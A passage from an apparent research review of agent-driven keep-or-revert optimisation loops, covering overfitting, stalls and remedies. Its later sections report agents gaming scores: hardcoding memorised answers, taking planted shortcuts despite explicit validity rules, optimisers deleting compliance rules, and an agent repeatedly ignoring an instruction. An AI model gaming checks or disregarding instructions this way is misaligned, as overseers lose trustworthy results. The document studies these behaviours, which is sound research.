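REUSE kept no useless or harmful changes in any of the 60 runs. With 2,000 examples, it kept only 3.2 changes per run and gained 7.02 points, almost exactly as much as the loop that kept any apparent gain. Its main advantage is therefore a shorter list of changes that a person can trust, rather than a better program. The simpler loop's mistakes reduced its accuracy very little, and the greedy rule also performed competitively over whole runs in Hu and Tang's experiments.

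He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, report a much larger gap. They ran loops modelled on autoresearch for four language tasks. By iteration 300, the gains on the validation data used in the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times the gains on other data. In the pretraining task, the loop reduced the model's loss by 0.142 nats per token on the validation text but by only 0.058 on other text.

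These results may differ from the earlier ones because He and colleagues deliberately chose held-out text and questions of a different kind from those used in the loop. For example, one loop trained a model on school mathematics, and they tested it on science questions and harder mathematics. A change can improve performance on new school problems without helping with science. The measured gap therefore combines poor transfer with any overfitting to the validation examples, and separating the two would require fresh examples from the original source. The finding still matters to anyone who plans to use the program on other kinds of data.

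### Large and small validation sets

The reassuring results come from validation sets with thousands of examples, while Hu and Tang's final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions. These findings are consistent because scores on smaller sets are noisier. For a program that is right half the time, the standard error of a score is 12.5 points on 16 examples and 0.7 points on 5,000. A real gain of 3 points is usually detectable with 5,000 examples but not with 16.

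Fitting a small validation set also takes very little information. The answers to 16 yes-or-no questions contain 16 bits, so 20 one-bit replies could in principle reveal them all, while 50 such replies can reveal at most 1% of the answers to 5,000 questions. But results on a small set can be misleading even before it is reused, as in Hu and Tang's experiments, where gains were already inflated in the first round.

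Larger validation sets also use up more of the evaluation budget if each example requires a call to a language model. *RoboPhD* (2026) compares two set sizes for GEPA, a method that improves agents by evolving their text and code, on a budget of 1,500 evaluations. GEPA could test about seven candidates with 200 validation examples and about 13 with 100, and the smaller set led to better test results in all eight comparisons. *RoboPhD* also notes that the smaller set increases the risk of overfitting. When the budget is tight, it can be better to accept a noisier search and save some unused examples for a final check.

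### Checking on fresh data

Agents often skip testing on new examples. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, had coding agents write programs that play games, then tested the programs on hidden games. In a dungeon game, 65 of the 91 sessions that the agents ended themselves finished without a final test on any new random seed. The agents mostly reran games they had already used, and their final claims about performance were usually too optimistic. The script that runs the loop should therefore run the test on new examples, so that the agent cannot skip it.

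Giving agents new validation data partway through a run can also help. Huang and Xiao paused sessions and continued each one as two identical copies, one with the old set of test games and the other with a new set from the same source. With Claude Fable 5, the copy with new games did better on the hidden test in all nine pairs that finished, by an average of 12.4 points. Three more pairs did not finish. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear benefit. Most Opus 5 sessions were already close to a perfect score, and some Sonnet 5 agents never ran the new games.

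This seems to conflict with Hu and Tang's small experiment, in which drawing new questions every round made the results worse. But those loops used only 16 questions at a time, so every round gave a useless change another chance to score well by luck. Replacing the validation set occasionally is safer, if the new set is large enough to measure the gains that matter. The incumbent then needs a new score, because its old one came from different examples.

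He and colleagues use three sets of data. The loop scores every candidate on the first. Every ten rounds, a script checks the best version on an audit set, and if the gains there lag too far behind those on the first set, it restores an earlier version without telling the agent any numbers. Nobody looks at the results on the last set until the run is over. The audit set influences which version survives, so only the last set can provide an unbiased result. The last set should come from the same source as the validation data if the aim is to measure overfitting, and from the intended use if the aim is to find out whether the program will work there.

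The counting formula also shows how much the error bound grows when the held-out data is used more than once. With 5,000 held-out examples, if one finished program is checked once, the error is at most 1.9 points with 95% confidence. If a person checks ten successive versions and returns only "pass" or "fail" to the loop, the bound has to cover about a thousand possible programs and rises to 3.3 points. Returning the exact scores would weaken the guarantee much further, and the held-out set would in effect become a second validation set.

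## Where the loop stalls and what gets it moving again

Most long runs end with a string of rejected candidates. Sometimes no single edit to the incumbent would raise the score, although two edits together would. Other times a single edit would raise it, but the agent never proposes that edit. These two cases look much the same in the log but need different remedies.

### Two edits that only work together

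Suppose the incumbent scores 10, with higher scores better. Edit A alone lowers the score by 0.3 and edit B alone lowers it by 0.2, but making both edits raises it by 0.8.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Incumbent | 10.0 |
| With A | 9.7 |
| With B | 9.8 |
| With A and B | 10.8 |

For example, A might store a table in a compact format, and B might be a faster lookup routine that needs this format. With only one of the edits, the program has to convert the data on every call.

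If the two effects added up, the version with both edits would score 9.5. It scores 10.8, and the extra 1.3 points come from the interaction between the edits. Under the greedy rule, the loop tests A, gets 9.7 and reverts it. It then tests B on the original code, gets 9.8 and reverts that too. B would have gained 1.1 points on top of A, but A had already been reverted. More precise measurement would only confirm both rejections, because each edit lowers the score on its own.

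When two edits help only in combination, an agent can get past the stall in a single trial by proposing both as one candidate, because the loop scores only the finished version. A language model can choose such a pair deliberately if it can infer why the edits belong together. With blind search, fifty possible edits make 1,225 pairs, which would take 102 hours to test at five minutes each, compared with about four hours for the fifty edits alone. An instruction to make one change per round should therefore mean one idea, even if the idea needs edits in several places.

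A loop can also search combinations systematically. In *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination*, the language model writes several edits to separate parts of the program. The system discards any edit that causes an error by itself, then compares subsets of the rest, so it could keep edits A and B together even if each makes the program worse alone. Five edits make 31 subsets, but the system can compare them using an approximate score that takes little compute and only has to rank them roughly correctly. However, if A calls a function that B adds, A crashes by itself, so the system discards it and never tries the pair.

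A simpler option is to let the agent finish an idea before the loop keeps or reverts it. In *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026), where an autoresearch agent designs algorithms for finding stable molecular structures, the instructions allow up to three further repairs to a promising idea that failed at first. Such an agent could try A, see the loss, and add B as a repair. The limit stops it from tuning one idea forever.

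*ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) uses the same principle in a mathematical search called *basin-hopping*. To pack hexagons tightly, the program shakes up the best packing so far, improves the result step by step, and only then compares it with the original. Unlike simulated annealing, this search accepts only improvements, but a candidate can get temporarily worse before the comparison. The shaking starts strong, becomes gentler, and then the cycle repeats. The program fitted eleven hexagons with sides of length 1 into a larger hexagon with sides of 3.9245, compared with 3.9301 for AlphaEvolve's earlier packing. A coding loop can do the same by scoring an idea only after a few rounds of repair.

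### When the agent repeats itself

Qu and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Autoresearch*, recorded a stall without such a trap. Their ordinary loop used a DeepSeek model to adjust Karpathy's training script, with 30 five-minute experiments per run. In all three runs, the agent first tried a larger batch, which failed. It then lowered weight decay and changed the attention pattern, and the loop kept both changes. From the fourth experiment on, the agent repeatedly proposed the same two changes, and the loop rejected up to 22 proposals in a row. A smaller batch, which needed only one edit, would have improved the score at least four times as much as everything the agent had found.

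The prompt that Qu and Lu describe contains the best script, the adjustable settings and optional guidance, but no record of earlier results. Their baseline therefore probably repeated itself more than an agent that reads Karpathy's log would.

Git can keep the record of failed changes. The loop in *Autonomous Optimization of Numerical Algorithms by an AI Agent* (2026) undoes failures with `git revert`, which adds a new commit that cancels the old one. The failed commit stays in the history, whereas a reset would remove it, and the agent reads that history before each new change.

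### What long searches spend their effort on

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 searches of 100 iterations each, across four open-source systems, five language models and 16 tasks (six mathematical problems and ten from programming contests). All four systems maintain a population of programs and pick parents from it, so only some of the findings apply to keep-or-revert loops.

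The best program was a median of six parent-to-child steps from the starting code on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems. Most of the other programs, around 100 per run, were dead ends. The equivalent figure in a keep-or-revert loop is the number of kept changes, and four to six per hundred is within the range of Karpathy's sessions. A short lineage is therefore normal and not a fault of population searches.

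The searches also kept restoring code that they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of added lines matched a line that the same lineage had removed, typically five iterations earlier. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, a line that set a cooling rate to 0.99992 disappeared and came back twice. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the matches as exact, but according to their appendix they also counted lines where only a number differed and changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact repeats may be lower.

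This kind of cycling should be rarer in the kept code of a greedy loop, because the loop keeps a restored line only if it improves the score. The wasted attempts appear among the rejected candidates instead, as they did in Qu and Lu's runs.

Many late gains on the mathematical problems were no better than those from tuning an earlier program. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from partway through the runs and used a conventional optimiser, with 24 evaluations, to adjust the numbers in each, usually about six. This improved 22 of them. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the end of the same run, and 13 were at least as good. On a problem about spreading points inside a triangle, the full search reached 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of the run reached 0.886 (higher is better).

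The same check is useful when a keep-or-revert loop stalls. On autoresearch, 24 evaluations would take two hours, and the agent could then stop changing the numbers and work on the program's structure.

Structural edits were also more likely to help. Tuning was the most common type of edit, but edits that made the code more efficient or replaced part of the algorithm had about 1.6 times the odds of improving the score compared with other edits. Edits involving an outside library had 3.6 times the odds. The library figure is the least certain, because a language model sorted the edits and agreed poorly with a human about this category. If it is right, Karpathy's ban on new packages rules out one of the more productive types of change.

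The contest problems showed overfitting too. The searches used public test cases, and Pelleriti and colleagues later scored 30 of the results on the contests' private tests. Nine did better than the starting programs, nine did worse and twelve were unchanged. On one problem, two systems improved their public scores, but one gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and the other lost 1,610. A keep-or-revert loop that reuses a small set of test cases can overfit in the same way.

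### Fork-and-Flush

If a run can get stuck in many places, several runs of the same agent should end at different scores. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) found that eight runs on one programming-contest problem finished with best scores from 68.3 to 100.0, and that extra compute did not close the gaps.

They then asked a language model which submissions used similar approaches and drew a map from its answers. Each run mostly stayed in one region, which they call an *idea basin*. The map correctly predicted 85% of the similarity judgements they had left out when drawing it, compared with 50% for guessing.

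Their agents may submit as often as they like, and the best submission counts, so the best score is a ratchet even though nothing forces the agent to revert. The method changes how the compute is divided:

1. Four agents start with empty workspaces. Each gets about 6% of the total budget, and the run continues with the best one.
2. That agent works alone until the run has used 33% of the budget.
3. Four new agents each get a copy of its files but an empty chat history. Each again gets about 6%, and the best one continues.
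4. The same happens once more at 66%.

The *fork* copies the files, and the *flush* empties the chat. The chat history contains the reasoning behind the current approach, which tends to lead the agent back to that approach. A fresh agent has the same code but has to decide what to do next without that reasoning.

The three rounds use 72% of the budget, including the 54% of the budget that goes to the nine discarded branches. The work that leads to the final program therefore gets only 46% of the compute a single run would have.

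Cai and colleagues compared this with a single run and with *best-of-N*, which here means four separate runs with a quarter of the budget each. For each of 13 tasks, they did eight single runs and usually five Fork-and-Flush runs. The table shows the average scores on four tasks and the overall result. Higher is better.

| Task | Single run | Best of four | Fork-and-Flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing irregular shapes | 88.56 | 90.73 | 94.41 |
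| A programming-contest problem | 23.71 | 20.66 | 57.46 |
| Placing relay stations | 72.59 | 72.74 | 72.81 |
| Breaking encrypted puzzles, out of 200 | 155.3 | 141.1 | 144.6 |
| Normalised average, all 13 tasks | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The last row is the source of the headline figures, since 0.78 is 66.0% more than 0.47 and 44.4% more than 0.54. The tasks use different scales, so Cai and colleagues first convert each result $x$ with *min–max normalisation*:

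$$z = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}},$$

where $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the worst and best results on that task. The worst run gets 0, the best gets 1, and every task counts equally in the average.

The 66% is a gain on the normalised scale. On the tasks' own scales, the median gain was about 7% over a single run and 4% over best-of-four. On the relay task, the average score rose by only 0.3%, but that is a large step on the normalised scale because all the results were close together. The 66% also depends on the worst run on each task. If one terrible result on each task had doubled the distance between worst and best, the normalised scores of 0.47 and 0.78 would have become 0.735 and 0.89, and the gain would have shrunk to 21%.

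The method had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks, which is better evidence that it works. However, Cai and colleagues had tried out different schedules on six of these tasks, which may favour their method somewhat. On the thirteenth task, encryption, best-of-four also did worse than a single run, probably because splitting the budget hurts when a single attempt can run for up to two days.

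Flushing and forking each improved the average score, and combining them improved it further. Across eleven tasks, the average normalised score was 0.45 for a single run, 0.55 with flushing alone, 0.57 with forking alone and 0.71 with both. Flushing alone adds almost no overhead, but it was unreliable and did worse than a single run on five of the eleven tasks.

Telling the agent to try something different did not noticeably help. In each later round, two of the four branches were told to choose a different approach, even if the score got worse at first. Those branches won 46% of the 178 rounds, compared with the 50% expected if the instruction had no effect.

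A reminder may work better in other settings. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a script prompts the agent after every five commits to consider whether it has stopped making progress and should attempt a larger change. On one task, the agent then switched from Python to C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. This is a single example, and the agent might have switched anyway.

Forking on a fixed schedule avoids the need to detect when a run has stalled, which proved hard. In early tests with an automatic trigger, 15 of 25 runs used up their budgets before the trigger fired. Tiny improvements kept resetting the trigger, so the runs that most needed forking looked as if they were still making progress.

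Forking also helps only if the runs differ. Cai and colleagues gave three small models logic puzzles of increasing size and found that results varied most when a model did about half as well as a strong conventional solver. On very easy or very hard puzzles, all the runs had nearly the same results, so extra branches would have helped little.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) also clears the workspace, keeping only the best program. This removes notes and half-finished tools that might lead a new agent back to the old approach, but the agent loses whatever was useful in them.

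### Keeping a population: GEAR

A fork still ends with a single winner. *GEAR* (Jeddi, Le and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single incumbent with a small group of good versions throughout the run. It uses Karpathy's training task, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent.

In each round, the search picks a parent from the group. The agent either edits the parent (*mutation*) or transfers one idea into it from another version (*crossover*). After the usual five-minute training run, the new version joins the group if it beats the weakest member. It can also join with a slightly worse score if it uses less memory or takes a clearly different approach. In the example above, a version with only edit B might stay in the group long enough for the agent to add A.

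A formula decides which parent to use. In simplified form, version $e$ gets

$$\bar g_e + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+2)}{n_e+1}} + \text{novelty} + \text{coverage} + \text{recency}.$$

Here $\bar g_e$ is the average improvement of $e$'s children over $e$, $n_e$ is how often $e$ has been a parent, and $N$ is the sum of these counts for the whole group. The square-root term favours versions rarely used as parents. The novelty and coverage terms favour unusual approaches, and the recency term subtracts 0.2 from the score of the version used last. Typical improvements are only a few thousandths of a bit per byte, so rotation among versions probably matters much more in this formula than past success.

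Jeddi and colleagues compared the ordinary loop with three versions of GEAR. Each ran once, for 100 experiments. Lower scores are better.

| Search | Who applies the rules | Best after 25 | Best after 100 | Beat the ordinary loop's final score at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | | 0.9828 | 0.9823 | |
| GEAR-Prompt | the agent, from instructions | 0.9850 | 0.9800 | experiment 72 |
| GEAR-Fixed | a script | 0.9880 | 0.9791 | experiment 84 |
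| GEAR-Evolve | a script that the agent may edit | 0.9917 | 0.9766 | experiment 40 |

The ordinary loop found no improvements in its last 50 experiments, while all three versions of GEAR kept improving. But the ordinary loop was ahead after 25 experiments, so a population like GEAR's is a poor choice for a short run.

The smaller gaps could be luck. Adding each run's improvements back to its final score gives starting scores between 0.9964 and 0.9980, even though every run started from the same code. GEAR-Prompt's final lead of 0.0023 is not much larger than that 0.0016 difference. GEAR-Evolve's lead of 0.0057 is more convincing, but it also comes from a single run.

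The best run shows how edits interact. In experiment 2, GEAR-Evolve's agent added a ninth layer, which made the score worse because the large batch left too few updates to train the bigger model. The version stayed in the group, and the agent later found that a smaller batch helped. In experiment 37 it tried nine layers again with the smaller batch, which improved the score by 0.0027, and it later added a tenth.

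The smaller batch helped by itself, so this was not a true trap. A greedy loop can reduce the batch first and then retry the extra layer, as Karpathy's agent did in its early session. Even Jeddi and colleagues' ordinary loop returned to nine layers successfully in experiment 18, although it failed twice with ten. The loop needed a reason to retry old failures after the code had changed, and a good log can provide one without a population.

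The rules for combining versions worked much better as code than as instructions. GEAR-Prompt's agent used the same pair of parents in 28 of its 29 crossovers, and only 14% of the results joined the group. When a script chose the parents, 71% or 72% joined. GEAR-Evolve's agent also repaired the script six times, for example to stop it from pairing a version with its own ancestor, which added nothing new.

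### A loop that rewrites the search: Bilevel Autoresearch

Qu and Lu instead let a second, outer loop change the search procedure. The inner loop is the repetitive one described earlier. After every five experiments, the outer loop reviews the results, blocks settings that have repeatedly failed and suggests others. After every ten, it runs a "research session" of four calls to the same DeepSeek model. The model reads the search code, looks for a weakness, chooses a remedy from another field, and writes Python code to add it. If the new code fails to load, the system restores the old version.

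Each set-up had three runs of 30 experiments. The figures are changes in bits per byte, so more negative is better.

| Set-up | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | −0.009 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.009 |
| With guidance | −0.000 | −0.010 | −0.009 | −0.006 |
| With guidance and new search code | −0.065 | −0.011 | −0.058 | −0.045 |
| With new search code only | −0.001 | −0.063 | −0.039 | −0.034 |

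The full system improved the score five times as much as the ordinary loop did. In one of its two successful runs, the new code prevented the agent from repeating recent settings. In the other, it made the agent vary settings it had neglected. In both runs, the agent then found the smaller batch. Guidance alone blocked all changes to the batch size after a larger batch had failed, so the agent could not try a smaller one.

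The last row of the table weakens Qu and Lu's explanation. They report that the new search code in those three runs was never successfully applied or validated, yet two of the runs still found the smaller batch. If an essentially unmodified search can do that, the full system's successes may also be partly due to chance. Three runs per set-up are too few to tell.

Reducing the batch size also gave Karpathy's agent an early success, produced much of Rehearse's early lead, and was the basis of GEAR-Evolve's best result. Comparisons on this task therefore partly measure how soon a method happens to try this edit. Fork-and-Flush covers a wider range of tasks, which is a good reason to give it more weight.

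### Twelve weeks at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* describes how Amazon's book-recommendation team used the loop for real work. The team ran more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on two systems. One represents each book as a list of numbers to help find books that the same customer might buy. The other sorts books into groups and subgroups.

| | Finding related books | Grouping books |
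|---|---|---|
| Experiments | over 60, in 6 runs | over 150, in 15 runs |
| Time per experiment | 9–19 hours on several GPUs | 6–52 minutes on one GPU |
| Cost per experiment | hundreds of dollars | on the order of dollars |
| Score before | 3.79% | 0.348 |
| Best score | 6.90% | 0.735 |

The score for related books is the share of cases in which a customer's next purchase was among the six books the system ranked closest. The 6.90% comes from the best of eleven test dates. The average was 6.18%, which is still 1.63 times the score engineers reached in four weeks. The score for groups measures how similar the books in each group are.

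The paper calls about 65% of the grouping experiments "productive" and the rest a waste, because they crashed, repeated earlier tests or made trivial changes. It gives no keep rate, and a rejected change can still count as productive, so the 65% is not comparable with Karpathy's 2.9%.

On the first system, an agent that could change only settings and architecture reached 3.73%, slightly below the engineers' version, and one that could rewrite the whole script reached 4.17%. The team then added a stronger model that repaired each script before it ran, and the score rose to 5.48%. On its first use, this model fixed 14 bugs, including one that would have run an eight-GPU job on a single GPU for over ten hours.

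The last addition was a critic, which gives advice only if the best score has risen by less than 8% over five experiments. When it was triggered after three experiments, it reacted to noise, and waiting for eight wasted too much compute. After one stall, the critic wrote that the gap was "an input representation problem" and told the agent to describe each book by the books that people bought with it. The score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments and eventually to 6.90%. The team added these parts one after another, so some of the gain may come from running more experiments.

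The agent also solved a problem nobody had assigned to it. Purchase data covered only about 17% of the books, and the engineers' version ignored the rest. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed the gap and added a way to place the missing books by their text, which increased coverage 5.8-fold. It could do this because its instructions included statistics about the data.

But the agent did not learn to stop testing training for 100 epochs (passes through the data). It tried this at least six times, although the instructions said it caused overfitting and should not be repeated. Each time it found a reason why the new case was different. It also did not weigh how long an experiment would take against what it might learn from the result, and treated a 15-hour run like a 30-minute one. In one grouping run, 11 of 30 experiments failed because the evaluator timed out, and the agent did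 not work out why before a person stepped in.

Most importantly, the agent never questioned the score. It raised the similarity within groups by making many more of them, until the lowest levels contained single books. The team added limits and further measures, but no run met all three targets for similarity, consistent genres and group size. The team concluded that the targets conflicted and solved the problem with a processing step outside the model, which the agent had no way to propose.

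The paper estimates that the loop saved eight engineer-weeks, but this figure is doubtful because it includes the agent's wasted experiments. Neither score had yet been compared with actual customer behavior, although live tests were under way.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Compute | Bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Testing pairs of edits | up to 1,225 trials for 50 ideas | a score for each combination |
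| Keeping failures in git | none, apart from longer prompts | two commits per failure |
| Tuning the incumbent's numbers | about 24 evaluations | a list of numbers and their ranges |
| Fork-and-Flush | 54% of the budget goes to discarded branches | four workspaces and a protected copy of the best result |
| GEAR | slower progress at first | the parents, results and ideas of every version |
| Bilevel Autoresearch | about three minutes and four model calls per research session | backups of the search code and a check that new code loads |
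| Amazon's additions | a review by a stronger model before every run | a record that survives from one job to the next |

The Amazon team's rule of thumb is to prevent failures when experiments take a long time and revert them when experiments are short. A model call that catches one bad script is well worth making if the run would have taken 15 hours, but it may not be worthwhile for a five-minute run.

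Fork-and-Flush is worthwhile only in long runs, since each branch needs time to develop a new idea. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, model calls cost about $60 to $1,000 per run, and each run took 5 to 107 hours, mostly spent running the agents' own programs. But the branches can work in parallel, so with four machines, a Fork-and-Flush run could finish in roughly half the time of a single run on the same budget.

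## How agents raise the score without improving the code

Gaming the score, also called reward hacking, means raising it in a way that does not serve its intended purpose. This differs from overfitting caused by reusing validation data. A change that games the score may not improve the program at all, and an agent can make such a change without intending to deceive.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case in which every component worked as designed. A language model rated code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the first one's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. The score was the average error, so lower was better. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The first model then returned text without any ratings, and the evaluation script silently filled in a 3 for each missing one. The original ratings had tended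 to be too high, and a constant 3 was closer to the reference average. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the broken version, and only a human check revealed the mistake.

### Why a ratchet makes gaming worse

This would have produced one wrong number in a single evaluation, but a keep-or-revert loop keeps the broken version and compares later edits against it. An edit that restored the scoring guide would return the error to 0.96, so the loop would reject it. The loop would also reject a better guide with an error of 0.94, even though that would be a real improvement on the original.

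The acceptance rule also favours gaming over honest work. Suppose a share $q$ of an agent's proposals game the score and always succeed, while a share $k$ of its honest proposals bring a real improvement. The share of gaming among the kept changes is then

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,k}.$$

With $q = 1\%$ and $k = 3\%$, which is about the keep rate of Karpathy's two-day run, exploits make up 25% of the kept changes. In 700 trials, the loop would keep about 21 real improvements and 7 exploits. Late in a run, when perhaps only 1% of honest proposals succeed, half of the newly kept changes would be exploits. This assumes that each exploit still improves on the ones before it, which will often be false, but an agent that is honest 99% of the time can still produce an untrustworthy list of kept changes.

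An error in the evaluator can also lead a loop to keep harmful changes. In another of Wahi's loops, which revised instructions for reviewing contracts, a data-processing bug had labelled a contract as compliant even though it lacked the required tax clauses. The reviewing agent correctly pointed out the missing clauses, but the evaluator counted this as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which improved the score.

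### Memorised answers in the Quran-recitation study

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran a keep-or-revert loop on part of a real product that checks people's recitation of the Quran from memory. Speech-recognition software turns each recording into text, often with errors. The program must then identify the verses recited and divide the text among them, or reject the recording if it isn't recitation. The data came from 258 recordings, four of which were not recitation.

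The score is the sum of three error rates, for finding the verses, dividing the text and rejecting other recordings. Lower is better. The starting program rejected everything and scored 2.0.

Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (using GPT-5.5) each had three runs, with the same instructions and a limit of 30 experiments or one hour per run. Neither agent could edit the evaluator.

| Run | Best score | Experiments | Kept | Lines of code | Hardcoded verse numbers |
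|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.0875 | 13 | 9 | 202 | 0 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.0852 | 12 | 10 | 292 | 0 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.0621 | 13 | 11 | 341 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0061 | 30 | 24 | 456 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0101 | 16 | 14 | 387 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0050 | 22 | 21 | 486 | 41 |

All six runs found the same basic method. They standardised the spelling, used short sequences of words to find the right chapter, and then aligned the text with the verses by dynamic programming, a standard technique for matching two sequences. Claude Code's final scores averaged 0.078 and Codex's 0.007 (lower is better), a factor of eleven, but Codex ran more experiments. After 13 experiments, about when Claude Code stopped, Codex was at 0.026 to 0.044, which is lower than Claude Code's average by a factor of about two to three.

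Codex gained the rest of its lead by writing special cases for the remaining failures. One of its programs had an entry that recognised a single garbled transcript and returned the verse for that recording. Another had a rule for dividing the text that applied only when certain words were missing, a condition that fitted one recording. Claude Code refused to write special cases for individual recordings and described its remaining failures as "structurally unwinnable".

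The last column of the table counts the distinct six-digit strings in each finished program, because every verse has a six-digit number. A few of these strings could be legitimate constants, but Claude Code's programs contained no six-digit strings.

The set-up made memorising easy because the loop scored each program on the same recordings the agent was working on, and the evaluator printed the correct verse numbers after a failure. The instructions did not forbid copying these numbers into the code, so Codex broke no rule. Askarbekuly and colleagues call Claude Code a "generalizer" and Codex a "metric-maximizer" in this study, but warn that three runs on one task cannot establish a lasting trait of either agent.

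The keep rates were of little use as a warning. Codex kept 87% of its changes and Claude Code kept 79%, but both rates were high because the agents started from an almost empty program. A better clue was that two Codex runs had lower, and therefore better, scores than the labelled answers themselves, which scored 0.008 rather than zero because two of the labels were inconsistent. Someone should read the code of any program that scores better than the labelled answers.

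### What happened when the researchers closed the loopholes

For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues changed four things at once. They gave the loop 151 recordings and held out the other 107. They removed the correct answers from the failure reports. They told both agents in the instructions that a hidden test existed and that memorised answers would not help on it. Each run used a fresh copy of the project, with no access to the history of other runs.

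None of the six new programs contained a hardcoded verse number. The last column below leaves out the error rate for rejecting other recordings.

| Run | Experiments | Score in the loop | Held-out score | Held-out score for verses and division only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 12 | 0.0441 | 0.0796 | 0.0796 |
| Claude Code 2 | 7 | 0.0982 | 0.1534 | 0.1534 |
| Claude Code 3 | 8 | 0.0661 | 0.1306 | 0.1306 |
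| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.0075 | 0.0869 | 0.0869 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.0451 | 0.5882 | 0.0882 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | 0.0793 |

Claude Code did better on the full held-out score, averaging 0.121 compared with 0.251 for Codex. One recording accounts for the whole difference. The held-out set had only two recordings that were not recitation, so getting one wrong adds 0.5 to a program's score, and one Codex program did so. On the other two parts of the score, Codex averaged 0.085 and Claude Code 0.121.

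The agent that had memorised answers in the first study therefore wrote code that transferred better in the second, which the researchers had not expected. This is not evidence that the memorised answers would transfer, because the programs in the second study were new and the first study had no unseen recordings on which to test the old ones. The two agents' best runs were almost equal, and with three runs each, the gap between the averages could be due to chance. Codex's long tuning in two of the runs barely improved the held-out results, but it did not make them worse.

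We can't tell which of the four changes ended the memorising. Codex could no longer copy the correct answers once the failure reports left them out, and the notice about the hidden test gave it a reason to write general code. Holding out data might have had no effect by itself, because memorising would still have improved the score inside the loop. The paper's conclusion attributes the result to the notice, but its more careful analysis attributes it only to the four changes together. Separating their effects would take runs that vary one change at a time.

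The best of the new programs has replaced the hand-built one in the product. It scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings and the old program scored 0.760, which Askarbekuly and colleagues describe as about ten times better. But 0.5 of the old program's score again comes from one recording it should have rejected. On verses and division alone, the old program scored 0.26, so the new one is about three times better.

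### Planted shortcuts in BAITBENCH

Codex gamed the score without touching the evaluator. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do this when the shortcut is in the data. Each task contains a planted shortcut that improves the score on the visible test data but fails on a hidden set. The agents' instructions closely follow Karpathy's, including the rule to keep improvements and reset everything else.

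In the first kind of task, many rows of data come from the same source, such as one device. The number to predict for a row from source $e$ is

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ holds the row's measurements and $b_e$ is a fixed offset for that source. An honest model can learn the first term, which accounts for about 40% of the variation. The offset accounts for another 40% and has no connection to the measurements. But the same sources appear in the training data and the visible test data, so a program can look the offset up. The hidden set has new sources, for which there is nothing to look up.

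In the second kind of task, the visible test rows have near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answers. In the third, every label is a coin flip, so only a program fitted to the visible labels can reliably exceed 50% accuracy.

Each of seven agents had 180 runs, which covered three kinds of task at three dataset sizes, with ten versions of each combination and two prompts. One prompt was simply a request for the best score. The other added a validity rule, under which a gain did not count if it seemed to depend on leaked data, duplicates or overlapping sources, and agents were not to keep such a change as their final approach. Two language models then judged whether each final program gamed the score.

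| Agent | Gaming without the rule | Gaming with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi's low figures are misleading, because more than half of its runs logged no experiments. Among the runs that did, the rate was 46.8%.

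The second prompt named the shortcuts and ruled them out, yet the overall rate fell by only 6.2 points, and GPT-5.4 accounts for most of that drop. Agents that still took the shortcuts broke an explicit rule. Under the first prompt, one can argue that the agents did nothing wrong, because it asked for the lowest error and they found a way to lower it using the training data.

In 59% of the runs that both judges called gaming, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned the method's validity in its own notes. With the validity rule, more agents admitted that the method was invalid, but many of them submitted it anyway. Asking agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid didn't help either. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, agents gamed the score in 56.3% of those with this step and 55.6% of those without it.

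Agents gamed 82.5% of the tasks with overlapping sources and 72.5% of those with near-copies, but only 16.3% of those with random labels. When a gaming run is compared with an honest run under the same conditions, the gaming run has more kept changes about 76% of the time. This fits the arithmetic of the ratchet, although it is only a correlation.

Prasad and colleagues also ran Karpathy's original repository with five agents and found no cheating, even after telling the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results. They credit the repository's clear instructions and its rules for logging and git. Those rules can't be enough, because agents cheated on BAITBENCH under nearly the same ones. Perhaps the original task offers fewer easy shortcuts.

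### How much depends on the model

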